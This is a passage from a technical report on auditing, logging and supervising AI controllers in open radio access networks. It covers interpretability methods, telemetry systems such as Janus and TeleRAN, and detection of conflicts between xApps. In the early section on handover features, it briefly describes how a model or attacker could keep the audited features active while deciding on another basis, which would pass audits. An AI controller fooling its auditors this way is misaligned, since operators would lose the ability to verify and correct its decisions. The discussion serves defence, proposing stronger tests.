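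The drop to 0 percent is also odd, because a model that had merely lost the concept should still guess about half of the yes-or-no questions correctly. The zero score suggests that the removal either pushed the model towards one wrong answer or stopped it from giving a usable answer. Jiang and colleagues do not report what the model answered.

The random features may not have been a fair comparison either. The paper says only that they came from the same layer. If most of them were rarely active on these questions, removing them would do less damage regardless of what they represented. Random features with similar activity would be a stricter control.

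### Why a necessary feature does not make a decision safe

Jiang and colleagues infer that if the handover features are active and the decision follows them, the decision is based on the handover rule. But removing the features shows only that the model needs them to answer correctly. A model might use them to recognise that a question is about handover, and then decide using the −105 dBm shortcut. Removing the features would still ruin its answers, so the model would pass the pre-deployment tests. In use, the features would be active, and every decision that happened to agree with the A3 condition would pass the audit.

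The researchers describe a similar weakness, in which an attacker could keep the right features active while the model decides on some other basis. They suggest repeating the removals on recent traffic, but that would not expose the model in this example. A better test would activate the A3 features artificially when the A3 condition does not hold. If the decision doesn't change, the model is basing it on something else.

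This evidence has several other limitations as a basis for a safe controller. The model answered questions about recorded events and got about four in ten wrong. It never controlled a network, where each decision changes the measurements used for the next one. Procedures that depend on earlier messages, such as conditional handover, need detectors more complex than a single numerical condition. Any update to the model can invalidate the audit. Nobody has measured how much time gating would add on a real platform.

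The method also does not apply to most of the controllers in this report, including the antenna tilt controller, which an auditor must examine with other tools. Jiang and colleagues restrict the method to language models because, they say, the reinforcement-learning, regression and tree-based models common in radio networks cannot be broken down into features in this way.

### Scoring the inputs

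Feature attribution gives each input a score for its influence on a decision. One popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory. It calculates how much the output changes when an input becomes available, and averages that change over all the orders in which the inputs could become available.

Suppose a tilt controller has two inputs, coverage and load, and gives tilting down these probabilities:

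| Inputs available | Probability of tilting down |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Coverage only | 0.5 |
| Load only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 |

Coverage adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.4. Load adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its score is 0.2. Together the scores account for the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.8. An auditor can see from them that coverage mattered more than load, but cannot work out the controller's rule, including the level of coverage at which it would have decided differently.

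The exact calculation also grows quickly, because the number of input combinations doubles with each new input. In *EXPLORA*, Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues (2023) tried SHAP on a controller that divides PRBs among three slices and chooses a scheduling method for each. SHAP took 26 hours to explain an experiment with four or more users. The scores were also hard to interpret, because another neural network compressed the KPIs before they reached the controller, and SHAP could score only the compressed numbers.

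Different attribution methods can also disagree. Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, built a controller that calculates its own scores. For each possible action, it computes

preference = weight₁ × input₁ + weight₂ × input₂ + … + constant

where a neural network chooses new weights for every situation. In a simulation with three phones and three base stations, its average return was 1.78, compared with 1.80 for an ordinary neural network and 1.43 for the best fixed rule. The readable form therefore cost almost nothing in performance.

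The scores agreed closely with two established methods, DeepLift and InputXGradient, but only weakly with GradSHAP. InputXGradient also multiplies each input by a local weight, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. The equation only partly explains the decision, because it shows how the weights produced the decision, but the weights come from a neural network that remains opaque.

### Describing behaviour

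An auditor can also study a controller from outside by recording what it does. EXPLORA, a system that Fiandrino and colleagues developed, represents each action as a point in a graph. The point stores the KPIs that followed the action, and lines connect it to the actions that came next. Building and summarising the graph took 2.3 seconds on average.

The researchers tested EXPLORA on the Colosseum emulator, with 7 base stations and 42 users in a layout based on Rome. The controllers repeated their previous action in about 5 percent of steps, and changed both the division of PRBs and the scheduling method in about half. An operator concerned about stability would want to know how often the controllers change their actions, which a score for each input would not have revealed.

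But the graph only records what happened after an action, so it doesn't show what led to the action. It also can't separate the action's effect from the effect of a change in traffic at the same time.

*SymbXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) makes such graphs smaller by replacing numbers with logical terms. For example, "inc(users, Q4)" means that the number of users has risen into the top quarter of its usual range. For the slicing controller, this reduced the number of possible points from 31,752 to 180. The loss of detail can matter to an auditor, because two values in the same quarter look identical even if only one breaks an SLA.

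Both systems can also replace an action that has a poor record with one that did better in similar conditions. EXPLORA raised the median bitrate by 4 percent this way, and SymbXRL raised the median total reward of a controller that schedules users by about 12 percent. These gains show that the records contained better actions than the controllers chose, but not that the explanations of those choices were correct. Duttagupta and colleagues judged the explanations by how compact and clear they were, and did not measure how well the explanations matched the controller.

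*SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to explain a controller's decisions fast enough for live use. It scores each KPI by comparing how the controller usually acted when that KPI was at its present level with how it acts on average across the KPIs. Each explanation takes 0.65 milliseconds, compared with 141 for SHAP on the same task, because the method relies on stored counts and does not query the controller. However, two KPIs that rise and fall together can both score highly, even if the controller ignores one of them.

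SIA nevertheless helped to find a design fault. A controller for an antenna array was supposed to favour the users with the best channels. When users from other groups were also present, the controller took capacity away from the favoured group 72 percent of the time, which caused interference. Jabbari and colleagues traced the fault to the reward, which included a fairness score based on all the data sent so far. As the totals grew, a single decision hardly affected the score, so the score stopped guiding the controller.

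They also found that a video-streaming controller was misreading its record of past throughput. The controller had learned to treat its bandwidth and throughput inputs the same way, although only the bandwidth input included forecasts. After a redesign, its bitrate was 9 percent above that of a version without forecasts, compared with 1.8 percent before. The redesign also added two forecasts and changed the forecasting model, so the correction may account for only part of the gain.

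### How faithful is an explanation?

In *Towards Transparent 6G AI-RAN*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues survey explanation methods for slicing and describe several measures of an explanation's quality. Fidelity is how often an explanation agrees with the controller. Coverage is the share of situations that a concise explanation can handle. Stability means that small changes in the input do not produce a very different explanation. They conclude that explanations produced after the fact are typically plausible but come with no guarantees.

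A copy's fidelity to the controller can be poor. When Fiandrino and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate their slicing controllers, the trees chose the same action as the controllers only 19 to 59 percent of the time. Even high fidelity may not be enough. If a cell is overloaded 1 percent of the time, a copy that is wrong only during overload still agrees with the controller 99 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore measure agreement separately for the situations that could cause harm.

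Guo and colleagues also recommend checking counterfactuals, which are statements of what would have changed a decision. Suppose that, according to an explanation, the controller would not have tilted the antenna down if coverage had been 0.5 instead of 0.6. The auditor can run the controller offline with coverage set to 0.5 and see whether it still tilts the antenna down. This works for any type of controller and requires no access to its internal calculations.

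### Replacing the controller with readable rules

Fidelity is largely no longer a concern if the explanation itself controls the network. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) present DeRAN in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It trains a set of formulas or rules to imitate a learned controller, then replaces the controller with them. They tested it on an indoor 5G network with 14 smartphones, where it made a decision every half second.

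For handover, DeRAN produced these rules, in which every quantity runs from 0 to 1:

1. Switch if the target cell's signal quality exceeds the serving cell's by more than 0.12 and the target's load is below 0.47.
2. Otherwise, switch if the serving cell's quality is below 0.32 and the target's is above 0.58.
3. Otherwise, switch if service has degraded by more than 0.50, the target's quality is above 0.63 and its load is below 0.42.
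4. Otherwise, stay.

The first rule resembles the A3 condition with an added load limit. An auditor reading the list can also spot a possible problem in the second rule. It has no load limit, so a phone with a weak signal may move to a cell that is already full. That may be better than losing the connection, and the operator can now decide in advance whether to allow it.

The handover rules earned 87 percent of the original controller's reward, and the formulas for slicing earned 78 percent. DeRAN also broke fewer service limits than the original in the slicing test, but only because it included a shield:

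| Slicing controller | Reward | Throughput violations | Delay violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| DeRAN | 78% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| DeRAN without its shield | 62% | 17.6% | 15.8% |

The shield corrects actions that exceed fixed limits. If a small neural network classifies an action as risky, the shield replaces that action with one that worked before in similar conditions. Other small networks calculate quantities such as "signal quality", each using only the raw measurements that experts have assigned to it. An auditor who reads only the rules therefore misses parts of the system that affect its decisions.

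Lu and colleagues froze the rules for their tests, but DeRAN is designed to let the original controller keep learning and to refit the rules to match it. Refitting could change the thresholds that an auditor approved, so each new version would need its own audit before it took control.

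## What must the network measure and record for a controller to be supervised?

An auditor approves one version of a controller. Once that controller is running, it needs a supervisor, either an engineer or a program, with the power to stop it. The supervisor has to know which version made each decision, what data the controller had and what happened in the network afterwards. Standard network counters provide only part of this information.

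### What a decision record contains

*Taming the Agentic RAN* describes a testbed in which two controllers changed slice quotas and a cap on the total. A slice's quota is the most PRBs it may use in one time slot. The testbed's software logged every observation, proposal, approval, rejection and enforced change on a single timeline.

A record of one quota change might look like the table below. The service limits, starting quotas, cap and time to enforcement come from that experiment, and the other values are illustrative.

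| Field | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | | Slice quota controller, version 3.2, with a fingerprint of the model file |
| Inputs | 14:03:10.000 | Slice 1 delay 21.4 ms (limit 18); slice 2 throughput 14.8 Mb/s (minimum 8); load on both slices |
| Settings before | 14:03:10.000 | Quotas of 22 and 18 PRBs; cap of 48 on the total |
| Proposed action | 14:03:10.020 | Raise slice 1 to 24 PRBs |
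| Check | 14:03:10.021 | Approved: the new total of 42 is below the cap |
| Acknowledgement | 14:03:10.060 | Base station confirms the command |
| Action enforced | 14:03:10.286 | Slice 1 starts to receive 24 PRBs per time slot |
| Outcome | 14:03:20.000 | Slice 1 delay 16.9 ms; slice 2 throughput 14.7 Mb/s |

If slice 1's delay had risen to 25 milliseconds instead, the supervisor couldn't have told from the proposal and the outcome alone whether the controller chose badly, another component changed the action or the base station never carried it out. A rise in traffic could also have caused the delay, so the inputs include the load.

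The log should also include rejected proposals. If a shield blocks a controller 50 times an hour, the KPIs may look normal even though the controller has stopped working properly. For the same reason, the log should show when a fallback controller was in use.

A version number can't identify a controller that keeps learning, because the controller's behaviour changes while the number stays the same. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the model file, solves this because any change to the file produces a different hash.

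All the times in the log have to come from a common clock. This was easy in the testbed because everything ran on one server, but in a live network the RIC and the base station run on different machines. If the base station's clock were 300 milliseconds slow, the log would show the new quota taking effect at 14:03:09.986, before the controller had proposed it. The log should also show when each measurement was taken and when it reached the controller, since the controller may have acted on old data.

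The network must also measure the outcome. An early prototype of the testbed calculated slice 1's delay from its quota and load. The result was the same in every run with the same settings, so it gave no evidence of whether the slice met its SLA. The researchers replaced the calculation with a probe that sent time-stamped packets to the phone. They also suggest using the log to compare the effect each controller declares with the effect that follows, and to isolate any controller whose actions don't match its proposals.

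### What E2 and O1 supply

To get performance data over O1, the operator creates a measurement job, which collects chosen counters over a fixed interval called the granularity period and delivers them in files or as a stream. According to iTecSpec's *6. Performance assurance specific operations and notifications*, an online copy of 3GPP's rules, the equipment may reject a second job that asks for the same counter at a different interval. A supervisor who wants figures every minute may not get them if another department already collects that counter every 15 minutes.

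*Taking 5G RAN Analytics and Control to a New Level* (Foukas, Radunovic and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual interval for 3GPP's KPIs as a few seconds to a few minutes. E2 can report fast enough for xApps, but its reports, like those KPIs, are mostly totals and averages.

A 15-minute average can hide 20 seconds of severe delay, and a limit on average delay can permit it. iTecSpec's *5.1.1 Performance measurements valid for all gNB deployment scenarios* lists average delays by operator, service class and slice, as well as a distribution of delays. The distribution would show that some packets were slow, but not when, so the supervisor could not match them to a decision.

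On E2, a service model determines what an xApp can request. The model is a fixed list, built into the base station software, of the available data and commands and their level of detail. The standard specifies how to report the data, but each supplier decides what its equipment collects, so an application may need data that the connected base station doesn't offer. Wen, Yegneswaran and colleagues call this mismatch the telemetry gap in *Towards Bridging the Telemetry Gap for Security Applications in 6G OpenRANs*.

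Closing the gap through the standards takes a long time. Foukas and colleagues explain that someone with a new need must define a service model, persuade a RIC supplier and a base station supplier to add it, and then convince the other suppliers in O-RAN. Suppliers have a technical reason to hesitate, because base station software must finish many tasks in well under a millisecond, and a new measurement that delays them can degrade service or crash the software.

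UKTIN's *PerceptRAN* (2025), the closing report of a UK project on open radio networks, adds that base stations often collect data separately at each layer of their software. Developers then struggle to match events across layers, such as a fall in signal quality and the scheduling decision that followed it, and supervisors need to make the same matches.

### Janus: small programs inside the base station

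In 2023 Foukas and colleagues at Microsoft published Janus, a system for adding measurements to a base station while it is running. It relies on hooks, which are fixed points in the software where an operator can attach a small program, called a codelet. Janus adapts eBPF, a technology that runs restricted programs safely inside the Linux operating system. Adding a measurement works as follows:

1. The supplier builds hooks into the base station software at points where useful data pass.
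2. A developer writes a codelet, and a compiler translates it into a simple form that other software can analyse.
3. A verifier analyses the codelet before loading. It rejects any codelet that might use memory outside its permitted area or run forever.
4. A patching program inserts time checks, which stop the codelet if it exceeds a set limit.
5. Janus loads the codelet, which then runs every time the base station software reaches the hook.

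The time checks are necessary because a codelet that is certain to finish may still finish too late. In one test, a deliberately slow codelet copied radio samples. It passed the verifier, but each run took about 51 microseconds, and the hook ran it 14 times per transmission interval. The total of about 720 microseconds exceeded the 600 available, and the base station software crashed. With a limit of 5 microseconds, Janus stopped the codelet early every time, so the measurement produced no data but the base station kept working.

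Janus has separate hooks for reading and for control. Codelets at the reading hooks can inspect radio samples, scheduling decisions, data queues and signalling messages, but can't change them. Codelets at the control hooks can alter packets to and from the radio, the scheduler's decisions and the messages that manage phones' connections. An operator can therefore let an outside auditor measure the network but not change it.

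Control hooks have further safeguards. Each accepts only one codelet at a time, and the supplier must provide a default action, such as sharing PRBs equally, for when the codelet fails or runs out of time. Janus unloads the codelet after a set number of timeouts. These safeguards don't catch a bad decision that arrives on time, such as giving every PRB to one slice, so a control hook still needs a shield that checks the action itself.

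The verifier doesn't guarantee correct measurements either. Foukas and colleagues acknowledge that a codelet with a formatting mistake can pass verification and then send garbled data. Engineers should test each new measurement against a known value before a supervisor relies on it.

The researchers built 18 applications:

| Purpose | Number | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 10 | Calculate eight standard KPIs; export raw scheduling data for each direction |
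| Inference | 4 | Detect radio interference; predict signal quality, processing time and the data waiting on phones |
| Control | 4 | Schedule slices in three ways; coordinate neighbouring cells |

The eight KPIs show that codelets can reproduce standard reports without a new service model. Each KPI took 152 to 232 lines of code to calculate.

Janus added little overhead. An empty hook took less than a nanosecond, and the slowest application took less than 8 microseconds in 99.999 percent of runs, within the design budget of 20. The researchers loaded all ten monitoring applications on a 5G cell sending 1 gigabit per second and receiving 45 megabits per second, and saw no change in link performance. Janus also needed a dedicated processor core. The tests used commercial-grade software and real phones in a laboratory. They did not include massive antenna arrays, which would leave less spare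 time for codelets.

### jbpf and later measurements

Microsoft released the core of Janus as an open-source library, jbpf, in February 2025. The announcement, *Project Janus* (bradunov, 2025), quotes several suppliers that had adopted the technology, including Capgemini, but names no operator using it on a live network.

Researchers at Northeastern University have since tested jbpf on OCUDU, an open-source base station program formerly called srsRAN (Feraudo, Shirkhani and colleagues, 2026, *Bringing dApps to OCUDU*). They used one hook from Microsoft's earlier version and wrote another, then streamed radio samples to a separate application while one phone sent and received data through a commercial radio unit.

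Throughput was about 490 megabits per second to the phone and 72 from it, with or without the measurements. Processor use rose from about two cores to four, mainly because the programs that collect the data check for it continuously. Power use rose by a few watts at most. The system typically sent data on 115 to 120 microseconds after the hook. It could only report data, because the researchers were still developing its control functions.

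O'Shea, Pennybacker and Kharchenko (2026), in *Real-Time dApps for AI-RAN*, also measured jbpf, for the company DeepSig. Running a small codelet at a hook took 1.54 microseconds, but a request and its reply took 152 microseconds, because the codelet leaves its result in a buffer that another part of jbpf checks only at intervals. DeepSig needed answers within 100 microseconds for scheduling decisions, so its own platform calls code inside the base station directly. A decision log doesn't need that speed, since a record can arrive a little later as long as it arrives with the correct timestamp.

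O'Shea and colleagues also tested what happens when the program receiving the data can't keep up. They sent 20,000 measurements, one every half millisecond, to a program that regularly paused for 5 milliseconds.

| Method | Typical age of newest data received | Measurements lost |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer with eight places | 3.15 ms | 4,457, all counted |
| Queue that keeps everything | 982 ms | None reported |
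| Keep only the newest | 0.5 ms | 10,588, not counted |

A supervisor can work with a known number of missing records, but unreported losses are worse because the missing measurements might include the moment when a slice failed. Old data are dangerous for a monitor that must react quickly. If a slice's delay can rise by 1 millisecond every 100 milliseconds, it could rise by almost 10 milliseconds before the monitor detected the change in data from the full queue. Each stream should therefore carry time stamps and a running count of lost measurements.

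Tests on an idle machine can make such delays look harmless. For one type of control message, the slowest 0.1 percent of exchanges took at least 13 microseconds when the base station was off and at least 492 microseconds when it was transmitting. The median rose only from 11 to 12 microseconds.

### TeleRAN: observing from outside

Hooks work only if the supplier adds them, but TeleRAN, which Wen and colleagues presented in February 2026, observes the base station without changing its software. It runs on the base station's server and uses eBPF in the operating system to copy control messages between parts of the base station or between it and the core network. A separate program decodes the copies using 3GPP's published message formats, so the same code should work with equipment from any supplier that follows the standard.

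The prototype extracts 14 standard performance counters, such as attempted and successful connections, and 10 items for security monitoring, such as the encryption method a phone is using. It works with two unmodified open-source base station programs. In a simulated 5G network, it added less than a millisecond to the processing of control messages and used less than 4 percent of one processor core. An ordinary packet-recording tool slowed the same messages so much that a phone lost its connection.

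TeleRAN can observe only what crosses these interfaces. The scheduler allocates PRBs inside the base station, and the prototype does not measure these allocations, so it could not confirm the quota change in the log entry. The prototype also reads only unencrypted messages, but production networks use heavy encryption. Wen and colleagues propose reading messages just before encryption or just after decryption, which in some cases would mean attaching probes to the encryption software.

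| Source | What it can show | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| E2 and O1 | Predefined KPIs | The supplier's counters and service models |
| Janus and jbpf | Internal data, including each scheduling decision | The supplier's hooks |
| TeleRAN | Control messages between network components | Access to unencrypted messages |

An operator would benefit from combining the base station's reports with TeleRAN's message counts. If the base station reports 1,000 successful connections in an hour and TeleRAN counts 800 in the messages, at least one of the two figures is wrong.

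### Acknowledged but not carried out

*Taming the Agentic RAN* reports that the E2 interface for slices was only an emulator in the version of OpenAirInterface used for its testbed. OpenAirInterface is a widely used open-source base station program. The interface filled its reports with random data and acknowledged commands without passing them to the scheduler. OpenAirInterface's documentation did say that it supported this service model only with emulated equipment, but anyone who relied on the interface's responses would have recorded a series of successful quota changes when the quotas had not changed.

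The researchers wrote their own code to enforce quotas and tested it by sending one phone more data than the cell could carry, then raising the phone's quota from 13 to 38 PRBs. Throughput at the phone rose from 17.0 to 43.1 megabits per second, and the scheduler's counter matched the quota. They changed the quota through a file instead of the E2 interface, so the interface's false acknowledgements could not affect the result.

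Supervisors should measure enforcement independently of acknowledgements. For a slice quota, this means comparing the command with the PRBs the scheduler allocates. The slice has to be busy during the test, because a slice that needs only 10 PRBs will use 10 whether its quota is 22 or 24. For antenna tilt, the supervisor could check whether signal readings at the edge of the cell change as expected, since software that reports the antenna's angle may just repeat the last command.

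A supervisor needs measurements from the receiving end as well as from the scheduler, because even a correct quota does not guarantee service. When the testbed carried heavy traffic to two phones, one of them sometimes received almost nothing, although the scheduler's counter still matched the quota. The researchers attributed this to the limited computing power available for the simulated radio link. In another check, traffic from a phone was looping back inside the network without reaching its destination, while traffic to the phone arrived normally.

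Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, proved more generally that a monitor's safety guarantee depends on having enough measurements from trusted sources.

### What observation costs

Decision records take up little space compared with raw radio samples. If each record is 2 kilobytes, a controller that acts every five seconds would produce about 35 megabytes a day, and one that acts ten times a second would produce about 1.7 gigabytes. Foukas and colleagues put raw radio samples at more than 1.5 gigabits per second for a cell with four antennas, or over 16 terabytes a day.

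Processing data inside the base station reduces the amount that must be exported. To detect interference, Janus used one codelet to find PRBs that no phone was using and another to export samples only from those. This cut the data rate from 172 to 4.5 megabits per second. But nobody can examine the discarded samples later. An operator could keep the last few minutes of detailed data in a temporary buffer and save it only when a monitor raises an alarm.

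Some records also reveal what subscribers do. TeleRAN can extract a phone's temporary identity from signalling messages and exports its data unencrypted, and Wen and colleagues leave stronger protection to future work. Janus's reading hooks can expose users' packets, so even read-only access can do harm. A handover record shows which cell a phone was in and when, whereas a slice-quota record needs no information about individuals. A series of handover records traces a person's movements, and replacing the phone's identity with a code may not hide who the person is if the trail begins at the same house every morning. Operators should therefore delete records of individual phones sooner than records of whole slices.

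Secrecy can also limit what a supervisor sees. UKTIN notes that established suppliers often restrict access to their equipment's data and control interfaces. Feraudo and colleagues note that operators consider some signals too sensitive to leave the base station. Suppliers also have some reason to worry about sharing decision logs, because a competitor could use enough of the logged inputs and actions to train a copy of the controller.

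For a controller to be supervised, its supplier must provide the inputs, the proposed actions and a way to measure what the base station enforced. An operator is in the best position to insist on these before it buys the controller. The supplier doesn't have to hand over the model. A hash identifies the version without revealing its contents, and an auditor can examine sensitive records on the operator's premises.

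## How do controllers with different goals conflict, and how are conflicts found?

Service can get worse even when every controller's logged decisions match what its designers intended. One possible cause is a conflict, in which one controller's changes undo or spoil another's. Most research on conflicts concerns xApps, because an operator can run xApps from several suppliers on the same RIC, and each supplier usually trains and tests its own separately.

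### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict. The examples below come from *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers.

| Type | How the controllers interfere | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | They change the same setting | A load balancer changes a handover offset so that phones leave a crowded cell sooner. An application that prevents premature handovers changes it back |
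| Indirect | They change different settings that are known to affect the same KPI | One application changes antenna tilt and another the handover offset. Both move the boundary where phones switch cells |
| Implicit | One harms the other's KPI through a link that nobody has recorded | An energy saver switches off one of a cell's frequency bands. Throughput falls, and the application responsible for throughput has no information about the cause |

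In a direct conflict, the later command overwrites the earlier one, and the application that sent the earlier command isn't notified. Because its command didn't have the intended effect, that application tries again in the next cycle, and the conflict keeps recurring.

Researchers define the third type, implicit conflict, in different ways. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) counts a conflict as implicit if its effect is missing from the operator's catalogue of known links, so the conflict becomes indirect as soon as someone adds the link. In *ZODIAC* (2026), a conflict is implicit if applications each stay within their own limits but together break a hidden limit of the whole system. Detection rates for "implicit conflicts" may therefore not be comparable across studies.

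### One RIC, two RICs or two layers

The two applications that send conflicting commands for the handover offset would normally run on one RIC, which receives both commands and can compare them. Conflicts between RICs are harder to detect. Suppose two near-real-time RICs control neighbouring districts. An application on the first raises a cell's power to fill a coverage hole at the boundary, and the stronger signal interferes with phones in the second district. The second RIC never receives the command to raise the power. Wadud and colleagues report that O-RAN has no specification for resolving such conflicts, so operators depend on management interfaces or separate agreements.

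Conflicts can also arise between layers. An rApp might set a policy to gather night-time traffic in a few cells so the others can sleep, while an xApp spreads the phones out again to shorten delays. The xApp can act several times a second, so it may undo the policy's effect long before the rApp next reviews the policy.

### What the commands reveal

An xApp has to register with its RIC for the settings it will change and the KPIs it will receive. Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN*, point out that these subscriptions are enough to identify direct conflicts before the xApps run. Software only has to look for two xApps that subscribe to the same setting.

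The subscriptions contain nothing about how settings affect KPIs. To find the conflict between tilt and handover offset, someone must already know that both move the cell boundary. If nobody does, the operator usually discovers the conflict only after service gets worse.

A subscription shows only that a conflict is possible, because controllers can share a setting without harm. If one controller meets its goal with any handover offset from 1 to 4 decibels and another with any from 3 to 6, an offset of 3.5 decibels works for both.

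Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, checked commands on a laboratory 5G network with five phones and three slices. One application set each slice's share of the cell's capacity. Another guaranteed 40 percent of the cell to one phone in each slice. A program searched the command log for three problems during a 17-minute run:

| Problem | Researchers' label | Episodes |
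|---|---|---|
| A phone's guarantee exceeds its slice's share | Direct | 147 |
| The guarantees add up to more than the whole cell | Indirect | 49 |
| A slice's share changes at least four times in a short period | Implicit | 11 |

The experiment's design made the first two problems inevitable, because no slice could receive more than 39 percent and three guarantees of 40 percent add up to 120 percent. The 147 direct episodes consist of three for each of the 49 indirect ones. The experiment shows that the checks work on real equipment, but it does not measure how often such conflicts would occur in practice.

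All three checks use only the commands, so they would miss a conflict that shows up only in a KPI, despite the "implicit" label. They can also overstate the harm. In the first 150 control cycles, slices used more than their share in 39 percent of the measurements, because the base station treated the share as a weight rather than a hard limit. The network may therefore sometimes have been able to meet a guarantee that looked impossible from the commands.

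### PACIFISTA: profiling each application alone

To find conflicts that the commands don't reveal, engineers can study the applications before deployment. Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *PACIFISTA*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2024, describe a system that works as follows:

1. The developer lists the settings that the application controls.
2. Engineers run the application in a sandbox, such as a network emulator, under a fixed set of conditions. They record how often it chooses each value of a setting and which KPIs result. They repeat this for every set of conditions that matters to the operator.
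3. Software builds a graph with lines from applications to their settings and from settings to the KPIs they affect. If lines from two applications meet at a setting, the conflict is direct. If they meet only at a KPI, it is indirect or implicit.
4. For each pair of applications, the software measures how much their recorded behaviour and KPIs differ, and combines the KPI differences into a severity score from 0 to 1.
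5. The operator sets the highest severity it will tolerate. The software admits applications in order of priority and leaves out any that would exceed this limit alongside one it has already admitted.

The comparison in step 4 uses cumulative curves, which show how often a value was at or below each level. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) distance is the largest vertical gap between two curves. The other measure, INT, is

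INT = √(area between the curves ÷ range of values)

Suppose that application A always gives a slice 10 PRBs, B always gives it 12 and C always gives it 40, on a range of 50:

| Pair | K-S distance | INT distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | √(2 ÷ 50) = 0.20 |
| A and C | 1 | √(30 ÷ 50) = 0.77 |

The K-S distance detects that two applications behave differently, while INT is better at showing by how much.

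Brach del Prever and colleagues tested PACIFISTA on the Colosseum emulator with one base station and six users. Three of the applications were reinforcement-learning controllers with a shared goal. Five others were scripts that chose a random division of PRBs every quarter of a second, each around its own fixed average. The best-known results compare the first script with two of the others, for the broadband slice:

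| Compared with script 1 | Severity | PRBs | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script 2 | 0.21 | −8.6% | −16.4% |
| Script 5 | 0.59 | −25.9% | −31.8% |

The abstract describes the first row as a 16 percent loss of throughput between applications "with similar goals", but the scripts had no goals, only similar average allocations. The learned controllers did share a goal, and the paper reports no comparable loss for them. It is also unclear what the percentages measure, because the paper describes them once as the effect of running two applications together and once as the difference between the two. The introduction gives a loss of about half for scripts 1 and 5 running together.

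The broadband slice did worse under script 2, but the low-delay slice got 51 percent more PRBs than under script 1, and its amount of data waiting to be sent fell by 84 percent. An operator therefore has to decide which KPIs count towards severity, and how much each one counts.

The tolerance matters just as much. At a tolerance of 0.25, only script 2 could run alongside script 1, while at 0.5, scripts 3 and 4 could as well. Brach del Prever and colleagues left it to future work to determine how much a given severity would reduce performance.

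### When applications act at different speeds

The severity score does not account for timing. If an energy saver sends a command every 0.1 seconds and a throughput maximiser every 5 seconds, the energy saver's setting applies nearly all the time. If both act once a second, the setting may swing back and forth.

Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, use the same profiles to predict what happens when two applications share a setting. They combine the applications' cumulative curves, with a weight for each:

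weight = (1 ÷ the application's interval) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ interval for all applications)

An energy saver that acts every 2 seconds has a weight of 0.83, and a throughput maximiser that acts every 10 seconds has a weight of 0.17. Suppose the energy saver, when running alone, keeps a slice at 10 PRBs or fewer 90 percent of the time, and the maximiser, when running alone, never does. When both run, the prediction is 0.83 × 90 percent, or about 75 percent of the time.

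The researchers tested the method on Colosseum with three users. The last two columns give the K-S distance between prediction and measurement:

| Energy saver acts every | Maximiser acts every | Error for PRBs | Error for throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 second | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.29 | 0.08 |

An error of 0.45 is large. It means that, for some number of PRBs, the predicted share of time at or below that number differed from the measured share by 45 percentage points. Throughput was easier to predict, partly because the two applications differed much less in throughput than in PRBs.

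The method assumes that each application behaves the same alongside others as it does alone. These two did not, because each changed the allocation by three PRBs at a time, starting from the other's last setting. In an extreme case, the energy saver might settle at 6 PRBs when running alone, and the maximiser at 36. If they took turns starting from 20, the slice's allocation would alternate between 17 and 20 and never get near either value.

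The weights are also approximate. If the applications act at regular intervals of 2 and 10 seconds, each of the maximiser's commands lasts 1 second on average before the energy saver replaces it, so the maximiser's commands are in force 10 percent of the time rather than 17 percent. Brach del Prever and colleagues suggest correcting the weights for how long each command stays in force. However, their example replaces the intervals with these durations, which in their formula would give the longer-lasting command the smaller weight.

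The prediction covers only direct conflicts. Whether the swings die down or grow is a separate question of stability.

### XAI4C: comparing what drives decisions

The conference paper *XAI4C*, by Varshney, Mungari and colleagues, presents a method for finding conflicts in a running network. When a KPI gets worse, the method uses SHAP's scores for the influence of each input to try to determine whether the cause is another application or something external, such as poor radio conditions.

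The system calculates SHAP scores for the controller's recent decisions and retrieves scores from an earlier period with similar conditions but good service. The difference between an input's two scores is its SHAP distance. If a slicing controller's PRB budget used to score 0.1 and now scores 0.6, the distance is 0.5, which suggests that a restricted budget is now driving its decisions. A classifier uses these distances to classify the cause of the poor service as either a conflict or something external.

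The researchers simulated a learned controller that divides PRBs between a broadband slice and a low-delay slice. In the first case study, an energy saver limited how many PRBs the controller could allocate. In the second, another application also limited how much data each PRB could carry. To test the external cause, they switched off the other applications and made signal quality vary 20 percent more.

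| Compared with PACIFISTA | First case study | Second case study |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in detection accuracy | 13.63% | 30% |
| Samples needed | 10 instead of 17 | 10 instead of 17 |

The widely quoted "up to 30 percent" therefore applies to only one case study, while the 41 percent saving in samples applies to both.

A later magazine article, also called *XAI4C* (Varshney, Puligheddu and colleagues, 2025), repeats the 30 percent gain for a similar set of applications, but gives XAI4C's own accuracy as 61 percent. The competing method must therefore have scored about 47 percent if the gain is relative, or 31 percent if it is in percentage points. If conflicts and external causes were equally common in the test, random guessing would have scored about 50 percent, which is higher than either figure.

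The competitor was also a scheme that the article describes as "inspired by" PACIFISTA, not PACIFISTA itself, which its developers designed mainly for use before deployment. The test covered only 200 time steps, a small sample for comparing two detectors.

Needing fewer samples doesn't make detection faster either. Each sample in the article lasts 1 millisecond, so needing 7 fewer saves 7 milliseconds, but calculating the SHAP scores for ten samples takes 330 milliseconds.

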